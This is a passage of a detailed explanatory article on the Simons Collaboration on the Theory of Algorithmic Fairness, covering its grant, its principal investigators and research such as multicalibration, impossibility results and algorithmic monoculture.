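# Principal investigators and institutions of the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness

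## The collaboration, its funding and its members

The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness is a network of theoretical computer scientists at universities in the United States, Canada and Israel. Its members work on mathematical definitions of fairness for algorithms that score or select people, and on the trade-offs involved in satisfying those definitions. The Simons Foundation, a private New York funder of mathematics and basic science, began funding the collaboration in January 2021. Omer Reingold of Stanford University directs it.

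### Algorithmic fairness

Many people outside computer science first encountered algorithmic fairness in 2016, through a dispute over COMPAS, software that some criminal courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again and to inform bail decisions. Angwin, Larson, Mattu and Kirchner reported in "Machine Bias", on the news site ProPublica, that COMPAS overestimated this risk for Black Americans and underestimated it for white Americans. The Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* explains that the story then became more complicated because the errors can be counted in more than one way. One can compare how often the software wrongly predicts that people will reoffend (false positives) or how often it wrongly predicts that they will not (false negatives). Soon afterwards Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that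 under most circumstances no such score can meet two common definitions of fairness at once. In 2018 a speaker at one conference described 21 definitions. Data Responsibly (2025), a course reader on fairness, still opens with the ProPublica article and includes the Kleinberg paper three entries later.

Group fairness is the family of definitions that compare averages, such as error rates, between a few large groups. For example, a court could use its own records to check whether, among defendants who were never arrested again, the software flagged the same share of Black and white people. Reingold calls this family the most commonly used and also the weakest. People within a group differ, so software can produce equal averages across groups and still treat some people badly. Theorists who met in 2020 to discuss the direction of their field went further, writing in *Visions in Theoretical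 Computer Science* (2021) that group fairness is easy to abuse and that insisting on it may do additional harm. Several sentences around that passage also appear, almost word for word, in the foundation's announcement of the collaboration, so the passage is probably best read as the founders' case for the research.

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. In course slides, Micha writes this condition as an inequality in which the distance between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance between the two people. The inequality does not define the distance between people, so what it requires depends on who supplies that measure.

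Scores are calibrated if, among people who get the score v, a fraction v have the predicted outcome. If software gives 1,000 defendants a score of 0.3 for rearrest, about 300 of them should be arrested again. This too is a statement about averages, so it can hold for the whole population while failing badly for some part of it. Much of the collaboration's best-known work concerns multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on every one of a large collection of possibly overlapping subgroups. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) describes guarantees of this kind as an attempt to bridge the gap between group and individual fairness.

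### The grant

A Simons Collaboration is a Simons Foundation grant that pays investigators at several institutions to work on one scientific problem. It has a director but no campus. Its principal investigators (PIs) are senior researchers who each hold part of the money and use it to hire postdocs and students. The people page of an older collaboration, the Simons Collaboration on Algorithms and Geometry, has separate headings for PIs, collaboration scientists, long-term visitors and former PIs, so membership can evidently change while a grant runs.

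The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, is easily confused with the collaboration but is a separate body, so a fellowship or a summer there is not evidence that someone belonged to the collaboration. The Institute runs semester-long programs on theoretical computer science and hosts visiting fellows. The Simons Foundation has funded some of those fellowships, as a call for applications in DMANET's *Reminder* (2020) shows. The Institute also worked on fairness before the collaboration existed, and *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) mentions its Summer 2019 Cluster on Fairness in the acknowledgments. Class Central's catalogue entry for the video *Algorithmic Fairness and Quantum Computation* describes Shafi Goldwasser, as the Institute's director, interviewing Cynthia Dwork and Guy Rothblum about its first summer clusters. All three later spoke at the collaboration's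 annual meetings.

The Simons Foundation announced the grant in June 2020 in *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*. The stated aim was to give the area firm mathematical foundations, as theory had done for cryptography and privacy. The announcement also listed problems that existing definitions handled poorly, including faulty data, people who act strategically, systems that combine several "fair" components, and conditions that change over time. These problems partly explain why the grant went to cryptographers and game theorists as well as specialists in fairness.

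The collaboration began work in January 2021. The Simons Foundation awarded its 13 PIs a total of $2 million a year for four years, extendable to seven, which comes to $8 million over four years or $14 million over seven. An equal split would give each PI about $154,000 a year, but the foundation reports only the total, so the actual shares may differ.

The collaboration's first four-year term finished at the end of 2024. The Simons Foundation's web page for the collaboration, *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*, and its reports on later meetings do not mention an extension. But the collaboration held its fourth annual meeting in February 2025 and its fifth in February 2026. The foundation's program for the fifth meeting, *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, described the collaboration as continuing its mission. The next meeting is scheduled for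 February 4–5, 2027, with Goldwasser and Jon Kleinberg among the speakers. Reingold and the Stanford researcher Sílvia Casacuberta acknowledged the collaboration's support in a paper dated October 7, 2026, and again four weeks later in Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*.

The most likely explanation is that the foundation took up the seven-year option, which would extend the grant to the end of 2027. The evidence on the amount is weaker and doesn't establish that the collaboration kept receiving $2 million a year after 2024, since a group can keep spending money left over from earlier years and acknowledgments tend to appear later than the work they cover.

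The research also has funding from other sources. In 2020 the Sloan Foundation gave Harvard $995,133 for a team led by Dwork to develop a theory of scoring functions from ideas about pseudorandomness and multicalibration (Sloan Foundation, 2020). That is more than each PI's share of the Simons money over the first four years, which would be about $615,000 if split equally. In the acknowledgments to *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), Lee Cohen credits the collaboration, a Sloan grant whose number begins with 2020, and a separate Simons Foundation investigators award. The Sloan number fits the year of Dwork's award, but the acknowledgments do not give the grant's holder. Han Shao, a co-author, credits the collaboration, the National Science Foundation and the US defense research agency DARPA.

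Such footnotes can also omit the collaboration's name. Pranay Tankala of Harvard, a co-author of *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, credits "Simons Foundation Grant 733782" and the Census Bureau, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone which Simons program paid. An acknowledgment that names the collaboration is good evidence that it supported that person, but much weaker evidence that it led to the paper.

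### The principal investigators

The 2020 announcement names only Reingold. The foundation's 2021 article adds Aaron Roth, Kleinberg, Katrina Ligett and Rothblum as members. The Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* and its 2025 counterpart list Constantinos Daskalakis as a PI, and the 2024 report lists Toniann Pitassi and Huijia (Rachel) Lin as PIs. In total, the foundation itself identifies eight people as part of the collaboration.

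Blum reports being a member of the collaboration in *Avrim Blum*, a home page that also lists Blum's teaching for fall 2026. Morgenstern names the Simons project as a current source of funding in *Jamie Morgenstern*.

Dwork's membership is inferred. Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Richard Zemel wrote "Fairness Through Awareness", the 2012 paper that introduced individual fairness. The Simons Foundation says that "several" of its authors became members of the collaboration. Reingold and Pitassi are two of them, and Dwork is the obvious third. Hardt and Zemel have each spoken at an annual meeting, in 2023 and 2025, but the foundation's reports call neither of them a PI. The core of the group was therefore already working together nearly a decade before the grant.

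The evidence for Goldwasser is circumstantial. The Simons Foundation's report on the first meeting, *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022*, groups her talk with those of Blum, Morgenstern and Dwork under recent developments in the field, and puts most of the guests under ethics or applications. Between 2022 and 2025, each of the eight stated members gave exactly one talk at an annual meeting, and so did Blum, Morgenstern, Dwork and Goldwasser. These twelve look like investigators taking turns to speak, although many outsiders also spoke.

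Besides these twelve, there was one more founding PI, whose name remains unconfirmed. None of the foundation's announcements or meeting reports lists all 13 together. Ashia Wilson of MIT was not the thirteenth, since the foundation described her as "joining the collaboration" in 2024, three years after it started.

In the table, the year in parentheses is the year of the listing. Where both columns give the same year, they are based on a single listing, which may not reflect the person's post in January 2021 or today.

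| Name | Institution at the start, or earliest listing | Institution now, or latest listing | Page that shows membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omer Reingold | Stanford (2020) | Stanford (2026) | Simons Foundation, founding announcement: director |
| Aaron Roth | University of Pennsylvania (2021) | University of Pennsylvania (2024) | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting: PI |
| Guy Rothblum | Weizmann Institute of Science and Apple (2024) | Weizmann Institute of Science and Apple (2024) | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting: PI |
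| Jon Kleinberg | Cornell (2021) | Cornell (2023) | Simons Foundation, 2021 article: member |
| Katrina Ligett | Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2021) | Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2023) | Simons Foundation, 2021 article: member |
| Constantinos Daskalakis | MIT (2025) | MIT (2025) | Simons Foundation, 2025 meeting: PI |
| Huijia (Rachel) Lin | University of Washington (2023) | University of Washington (2023) | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting: PI |
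| Toniann Pitassi | University of Toronto (2024) | University of Toronto (2024) | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting: PI |
| Avrim Blum | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (2022) | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (2026) | Blum, home page: member |
| Jamie Morgenstern | University of Washington (2022) | University of Washington (2022) | Morgenstern, home page: current funding |
| Cynthia Dwork | Harvard (2020) | Harvard (2026) | Simons Foundation, 2021 article: by inference |
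| Shafi Goldwasser | Simons Institute, Berkeley (2022) | Simons Institute, Berkeley (2022) | Simons Foundation, 2022 meeting: probable, not stated |
| Thirteenth founding PI | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Ashia Wilson | MIT (2024) | MIT (2024) | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting: joining, not a founder |

Six people are listed in two different years, and none changed institution between the two. Only Rothblum clearly held two posts at once. The foundation's 2024 program gives Rothblum's affiliation as the Weizmann Institute in the list of speakers, but as both Apple and Weizmann above the abstract of the talk.

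### How the sites work together

The PIs run their own projects with their own students and coordinate through regular meetings, though Seattle and Jerusalem are ten hours apart for most of the year. In 2021, the Simons Foundation described weekly research seminars and monthly meetings, with visits to each other's labs to follow. In its report on the February 2023 meeting, it said that the seminars and monthly PI meetings were continuing. The PIs must also send the foundation regular status reports. The foundation said at the outset that it would judge the collaboration's success partly by published papers and partly by whether more students and postdocs in theoretical computer science began working on fairness.

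The collaboration has held a two-day annual meeting every February since 2022. Members present work there, but unlike the seminars, the meetings are also meant to bring theorists together with people who know the applications or doubt the assumptions. In 2022 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked when it is legitimate to predict from a variable that merely correlates with the outcome, and Noam Barda and Noa Dagan described risk prediction at Clalit Health Services, a large health care organization in Israel. The 2025 meeting focused on generative AI. The foundation says this meeting deliberately drew on research from outside the collaboration, and in its report it identifies only one of the eight speakers, Daskalakis, as a PI.

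In April 2023 the collaboration held a workshop at the Simons Institute, "Multi-Group Fairness and the Validity of Statistical Judgment", on what fairness research might offer to statistics and data analysis more broadly. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) was on the program, according to its acknowledgments, which also credit the participants' feedback. The collaboration planned a gathering of its students and postdocs for that June, alongside FORC 2023, the annual symposium on the foundations of responsible computing, so that they could start projects with one another as well as with their supervisors.

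It is hard to say how much of the research would have happened without the collaboration and its funding. In its report on the 2024 meeting, the Simons Foundation credits "the close collaboration between the PIs" for the dramatic growth of work on multicalibration, but the foundation is describing the results of its own grant. Some of the members wrote the 2012 paper together without that grant.

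## Investigators who work on fairness for many subgroups

Four of the PIs, Reingold, Dwork, Rothblum and Roth, work on multi-group fairness, the collaboration's most developed line of research. The term covers multicalibration and related guarantees for predictors, which are algorithms that give each person a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of some outcome.

Each of the four brought tools from another field. Reingold had worked on pseudorandomness, the study of when simple computations can pass for random or very complicated ones. In 2008 Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a theorem by repeatedly splitting a set of inputs into pieces. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan observe in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that this proof can be read in retrospect as constructing a multicalibrated partition, though an exponentially complex one. Dwork co-invented differential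 privacy, a way of computing statistics so that no single person's record affects the result much. Rothblum came from cryptography and now also uses its proof systems to check data analyses. Roth's interests include private data analysis, game theory and mechanism design, according to the Vector Institute's speaker biography, *Aaron Roth*.

### Multicalibration

Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration with Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and Michael P. Kim, who were then at Stanford. Their 2017 paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, starts from a weakness of ordinary calibration. If a lender scored every member of a poor community at the community's average repayment rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members would lose loans they could repay. The conference version, *Multicalibration* (2018), came out more than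 two years before the collaboration began work.

The definition takes a collection C of subgroups, which may overlap. Write x(i) for the score of person i and p(i) for that person's true probability of the outcome. For a subgroup S and a score v, let S(v) be the members of S who score v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of S, every S(v) satisfies

|average of p(i) over S(v) − v| ≤ α.

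A predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every S in C. The definition allows some people to be set aside because some score levels contain too few people to check. Nobody observes p(i), so in practice a learner estimates the averages from outcomes.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score be about right on each subgroup, not at each score level within it. Suppose everyone in a subgroup has a true probability of one half, and a predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The predictor is multiaccurate on that subgroup because its average score is one half, even though it gives different scores to people with the same true probability.

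Roth came to the problem independently. Around the same time, Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu also protected a rich collection of subgroups, but they required equal error rates or selection rates, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues required calibration.

### The algorithm and why it stops

The algorithm can start from any predictor, even one that gives everybody 0.5. It then repeats two steps:

1. Find a subgroup and a score level where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α.
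2. Shift the scores of those people by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.

When no such set remains, the predictor is multicalibrated.

Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.20 and 200 of them fall ill. The score is exactly right for the whole group, but 35 of the 100 patients in one subgroup fall ill. With α set at 0.05, the gap of 0.15 is too large, so the algorithm raises the subgroup's scores to 0.35. The other 900 patients keep their 0.20, although only 165 of them, about 18 percent, fell ill. That error is within tolerance, but the correction has made the score of 0.20 slightly wrong for the patients who still have it, so it is not obvious that the corrections ever end.

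They do end, because each one makes the scores more accurate. Take a set with score v whose average outcome is v + δ. Writing o for each person's outcome (1 or 0), the shift changes the set's mean squared error by

average of [(o − v)² − (o − v − δ)²] = 2δ² − δ² = δ².

The algorithm makes a correction only when |δ| is larger than α. If each corrected set contains at least a fraction γ of the population, each correction cuts the overall mean squared error by at least γα². The error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(γα²) corrections, ignoring rounding. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 4,000 corrections.

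The limit in the original paper is larger because γ there is the minimum size of a whole subgroup, and far fewer members may share a score. If the algorithm groups scores into intervals of width λ, the number of corrections is of order 1/(α³λγ).

Finding the next set to correct can take much longer than correcting it. The running time grows in proportion to the number of subgroups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, it must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of that number. The algorithm can be much faster when the collection of subgroups has a structure that a learning algorithm can exploit.

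Each correction changes the score levels in response to the sample, so later checks that reuse the same data may detect patterns that exist only in that sample. The four researchers run the checks through a differentially private procedure, which limits the influence of any one record. This reduces the number of samples needed from order 1/(α⁶γ⁶) to order 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), multiplied in both cases by the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

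### Scores that no test can refute

Dwork gave a public lecture at the Simons Foundation on what a probability means for an event that cannot be repeated, such as whether a patient survives for five years. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona, proposes an answer of the same name, adapted from cryptography and complexity theory. All but Kim credited the collaboration's support.

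Outcome indistinguishability compares real outcomes with simulated ones. Each person's simulated outcome comes from a coin toss weighted by the score the predictor gives that person. A test takes a person and an outcome and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a family of tests if every test in the family outputs 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes, to within a margin ε. If half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which, then giving everybody a score of 0.5 meets the requirement. The scores can differ from the true probabilities as long as the tests cannot detect the difference.

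How much this guarantees depends on what the tester may look at. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a survival predictor at four levels of access:

- With no access, the board sees patient files and outcomes only. This level is essentially multiaccuracy.
- With sample access, it also sees the score of each patient in the sample, which makes the condition essentially multicalibration.
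- With oracle access, it may ask the program to score any patient it likes.
- With code access, it may read the program itself.

Predictors exist at all four levels, but the researchers proved, under plausible assumptions, that some predictors at the top two must be far more complex than the tests they pass. They use this result to argue that courts that rely on risk scores should at least let auditors query the software, since a file of past predictions allows only a weaker check. The theorem shows that the kinds of access differ, but not which queries a court should make.

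### Omnipredictors and online prediction

A machine learning model usually minimizes one loss function, a formula for how bad each kind of error is. Hospitals using the same model may weigh errors differently. A hospital that considers a missed illness nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat everyone with a risk above 0.1, while one that considers them equally bad should treat only those above 0.5. In 2022, Parikshit Gopalan of Apple, Reingold and three co-authors introduced the omnipredictor, a single predictor that can serve both hospitals. Each user converts its predictions into decisions with a simple rule, such as these thresholds. For any loss in a large family, the decisions do about as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison class.

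Multicalibration is enough to produce an omnipredictor. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) state in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that this holds for all convex losses that do not change too abruptly. Intuitively, among people with the same score, no subgroup in the collection has a noticeably different rate of the outcome. A comparison rule built from those subgroups therefore gains almost nothing by treating these people differently from one another.

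Roth's main contribution does not assume that future cases resemble past ones. In online multicalibration, the learner sees one person at a time and announces a score before learning the outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. If the adversary knew each score in advance, it could pick "no" whenever the score was at least 0.5 and "yes" otherwise, making every score badly wrong. The learner can prevent this by randomizing its scores.

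Gupta, Jung, Noarov, Pai and Roth gave the first algorithms for this game. They also showed how to turn the game's solution into an ordinary predictor learned from a fixed sample. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), by Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth, the original 2018 algorithm needs about ε⁻⁷ samples to reach an error of ε, compared with ε⁻⁴ for the one derived from the game. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10 million times as much data with the 2018 algorithm and 10,000 times as much with the newer one.

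At the 2024 annual meeting, Roth used the same methods to define trustworthy predictions. According to the abstract published by the Simons Foundation, predictions are trustworthy if the people who use them do best by acting as though the predictions were correct.

### Use at Clalit Health Services

The best-documented practical use of multicalibration is at Clalit, the Israeli health care organization. Barda and Dagan's team, working with Rothblum and Yona, ran the correction algorithm on two widely used risk scores, the ACC/AHA 2013 model for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures from osteoporosis. The concern was that both might be poorly calibrated for groups with little representation in the original training data. In its account of the 2022 meeting, the Simons Foundation says that central health predictors were correct on average but widely wrong on subgroups, and that multicalibration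 improved them dramatically. It gives no error figures from before or after the correction.

The team also built a predictor of death from COVID-19 before individual records of Israeli patients were available, when it had only rough group statistics from China. The algorithm could use these statistics because each correction needs only the average outcome of a set of people. Published death rates are enough to correct the averages of the groups they cover, but not to check every score level within those groups. Clalit used the predictor to identify members at high risk, decide who should be tested first and guide treatment.

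This work began early in the pandemic, before the grant started, so it is evidence that multicalibration is useful more than evidence that the collaboration's funding had an effect. The collaboration may have influenced Clalit's procedures later. Ran Balicer of the Clalit Research Institute said in 2024 that the collaboration's work and annual meetings had heavily shaped the rules Clalit follows when it introduces AI tools.

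### Objections to multicalibration

Calibrated scores can lead to decisions that many people would call unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts for two cities over ten days. The forecast chance of rain is 80 percent each day in the first city and 20 percent in the second, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts were as good as they could be, yet the first city's mayor can complain that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's. Equalizing the error rates would satisfy the mayor but would require worse forecasts.

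The four researchers reply that their work addresses discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns, and that unfair data are a separate problem. They give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Understating the risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalize error rates would harm them. This reply is convincing for diagnosis but less so for lending. If a group has lower salaries because of past discrimination, an accurate score carries that disadvantage forward, and the researchers accept in their paper that preferential treatment may then be justified.

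Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the subgroups. The paper defines them by a type of computation, for example as every group that a combination of four attributes can describe, so nobody has to list protected groups by hand. But no choice of subgroups will help if the data don't contain the attributes that matter. Dwork, Burhanpurkar, Deng and Zhang proposed constructing the collection of subgroups automatically. Their scaffolding sets are a small collection on which multicalibration makes the scores correct, not merely calibrated. They took the idea from the middle layers of neural networks, which learn useful representations of data.

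In practice, correcting a model may also add little if the model was well trained. The need is clearest when a system already in use is wrong for some group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selects high-risk patients for extra care. The software's calibration errors differed by race, and with a fixed cutoff, such errors can give groups different access to care. Casacuberta and colleagues note that common training methods already produce some form of multiaccuracy. Full multicalibration is harder to implement with standard software, and in experiments it has needed considerably more data.

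The theory offers some reassurance about trying the correction anyway, because the correction raises mean squared error by less than 6α compared with the original model, and any large change it makes to the scores is an improvement. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, published by the Simons Foundation, Charlotte Peale of Stanford reports that a model's degree of multicalibration is equivalent to how well it can compete with a separate model trained to predict its errors. This offers a way to tell whether a model needs the correction, since there is something left to correct if the separate model can predict the errors much better.

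### Cheaper guarantees and the data they need

Researchers have recently looked for conditions that are easier to achieve than multicalibration but keep most of its benefits. The leading candidate is calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy on every subgroup with calibration on the population as a whole. In 2025, Reingold, Gopalan, Casacuberta and Varun Kanade reported that multiaccuracy alone can be nearly useless for learning. In one construction, some rule in the comparison class is right 75 percent of the time, yet no way of using the multiaccurate scores beats guessing. If the scores are also calibrated overall, predicting "yes" whenever the score is above 0.5 does at least as well as the best rule in the class.

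Roth's group then worked out how much data each guarantee requires. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the minimum for multicalibration with error ε is about ε⁻³ samples. The proof uses a population with roughly 1/ε types of people, whose true rates rise in small steps from one type to the next. To be calibrated on every subgroup, the predictor must tell these types apart, and estimating each rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples per type.

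*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) settled the matching question for the weaker condition, and the answer depends on whether the predictor may randomize its scores. The table omits logarithmic factors and assumes the number of subgroups grows as a fixed power of 1/ε.

| Guarantee | Samples for error ε | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | ε⁻² | 4 times |
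| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized scores | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ε^(−8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 8 times |

The differences matter mainly when there are many subgroups. With a small fixed number, one can sort people by which subgroups they belong to and predict the average for each combination, which takes only about ε⁻² samples. Randomizing also has a practical drawback, since two patients with identical records may receive different scores.

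GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the construction that completes the fixed-score case of the November result in a run of about 24 hours. Lu and colleagues already had the method for randomized scores and both lower bounds by then, and they verified the model's proof. The construction can take exponential time, so a fast method with the same data requirement remains an open problem. The paper lists the collaboration among its funders and gives Roth's affiliations as Pennsylvania and an organization called Resolution.

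### Dwork's work on skill elicitation

These methods all correct scores using information people have already supplied. Job seekers with the same skills may describe themselves differently, and a modest person may leave out an important fact. LinkedIn reported in 2017 that US women listed 11 percent fewer skills than men in similar occupations with similar experience. Du, Dwork and colleagues therefore built a system that asks people for more information (*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, 2026). The paper credits the collaboration, and Dwork presented the work at the February 2026 meeting.

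The system reads a person's self-description and chooses follow-up questions from a fixed list that outsiders can inspect in advance. People can answer in their own style. One neural network estimates whether the person has the skill, and a small second network picks the question expected to make that estimate most certain. During training, the researchers repeatedly correct the first network for multiaccuracy, so that its errors have little correlation with five standard personality traits.

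The researchers tested it on simulated users, whose answers came from a language model trained on public professional profiles. The skill was leadership, and the system could ask two questions. The multiaccuracy correction reduced the fairness error from 0.048 to 0.002, against a target of 0.01, and raised accuracy on the test set from 93.7 to 100 percent. Only 20 percent of the simulated users had the skill, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 80 percent of the time. The simulation also assumed that users were truthful, and each "question" consisted of adding a skill to a profile and having the language model rewrite the summary. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform with real applicants.

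## Investigators who work on incentives, biased data and cryptography

Dwork simulated applicants who told the truth, and most work on multi-group fairness assumes that the training data is a representative sample of the population. The other PIs study what happens when such assumptions fail because schools and employers pursue their own interests, records leave people out, or nobody outside a company can check its calculations. Several of their best-known results predate the grant, so the researchers brought that work to the collaboration rather than producing it with the grant.

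### The impossibility theorem

Jon Kleinberg of Cornell co-wrote the proof that clarified the COMPAS dispute. In that dispute, positives are defendants who are later arrested, and negatives are the rest. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets out three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, negatives must have the same average score in both groups, and so must positives. ProPublica had objected to differences in the averages, and defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated.

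Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who are positives. Let x be the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. Under calibration, a fraction v of the people with score v are positives, so the scores in a group add up to its number of positives. The group's average score is therefore p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x(1 − p) = p(1 − y).

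If both groups have the same average score x for negatives and y for positives, this equation must hold for both base rates. With a base rate of 0.5 it becomes x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 0.2 it becomes x = (1 − y)/4. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Real scores are imperfect, so at least one of the averages must differ between the groups. For example, if positives average 0.6 in both groups, negatives must average 0.4 in the group with the higher base rate and 0.1 in the other.

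Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates. The two equations are then identical, and giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, though such a score does not distinguish between people. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. Even a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition a court should give up. Kleinberg told the Simons Foundation in 2021 that the result had appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony.

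### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as when employers all buy one screening tool. An applicant the tool rejects may then be turned down by every employer that uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that the employers can be worse off too, even if the tool is more accurate than their own staff.

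In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. It would often have found someone better with its own evaluator, because an independent evaluator's first choice is on average better than the algorithm's second.

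A firm may still prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate. Part of the harm falls on its competitor, since a more accurate firm that hires first leaves weaker candidates for the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, although both would hire better people if both relied on humans. The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, it is about 4 percent of the total value of the firms' hires. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

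Robert Kleinberg, a different Kleinberg at Cornell, and two colleagues studied how harmful algorithmic monoculture could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms acting in their own interest still obtain at least half the best achievable total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this result reassuring, and it does rule out collapse, but a guarantee of one half still permits a large loss. The guarantee also requires that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

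*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications made to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them using applicants' results in online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received a negative recommendation every time. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, this would happen to about one person in 6,000. This comparison overstates the effect of shared software, since some applicants would do badly with any evaluator, but the researchers' other tests also found more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance predicts. They then ran every model on every applicant. Each person would have passed at least one, but applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below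 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to give the same answers even when they are wrong, so buying models from different vendors may not solve the problem.

Kleinberg and Raghavan credit a separate Simons Investigator Award in their acknowledgments and do not name the collaboration. But Reingold presented monoculture as one of the collaboration's research threads in 2024, according to the Simons Foundation. Kleinberg has also modeled online platforms that mistake impulsive clicks for what users want, and college admissions policies whose benefits extend to the students' children.

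### Biased data and pessimism traps

Avrim Blum of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago showed that fairness rules, which usually reduce accuracy somewhat, can improve it when the training data are biased. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider a large group A with reliable records and a smaller group B, some of whose successes are missing from the data.

Suppose the best hiring rule would select 300 people from group B, of whom 200 would do well and 100 badly. If two thirds of the successes are missing from the records, the data contain about 67 successes and 100 failures. A program that minimizes errors on these data will reject everyone in group B.

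Equal Opportunity, a group fairness rule, requires the program to select the same share of the successful people in each group. A program that rejects all of group B must then reject all of group A as well, and the sound records make that very costly. The best rule also still satisfies the requirement, because the missing successes disappear at the same rate whether or not the rule would have selected them. Let r be group B's share of the population, β the share of its successes that remain in the data, and η the error rate of the best rule. Blum and Stangl prove that the program recovers the best rule if

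(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

In the example, β and η are both one third. If group B is a quarter of the population, the left side is about 0.22, so recovery succeeds.

Equal Opportunity can handle both missing records and biased evaluators who have marked successful people as failures. Adding a requirement of equal false positive rates still works for missing records but fails when evaluators are biased in this way. Requiring equal selection rates fails even when the best decision rule makes no errors.

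The result assumes unlimited data and equal base rates, and the impossibility theorem does not apply when base rates are equal. The result therefore supports Equal Opportunity when the groups are alike but their records differ, and provides little evidence about groups whose true rates differ. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust.

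Blum's more recent work concerns people who give up on an opportunity because others like them did, which the philosopher Jennifer Morton calls a pessimism trap. *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions* (Blum, Diana and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges the collaboration's support, models this as an information cascade. In the model, people choose in turn between an ambitious option and a modest one. Each has a private hint about which is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not how those choices turned out.

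Suppose the ambitious option is better and each person's hint is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two people both receive wrong hints, they choose the modest option. The third person should then choose it too, even with a hint favoring the ambitious option, because two hints outweigh one. After that, nobody's choice reveals anything new, so everyone keeps choosing the modest option. Counting all the ways one option can get two choices ahead, this happens about 16 percent of the time, even though everyone reasons correctly.

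A government could subsidize the ambitious option, but the size of the subsidy matters. In this example, let the right choice be worth 1 and the wrong one 0:

- Below 0.40, the subsidy changes nobody's choice.
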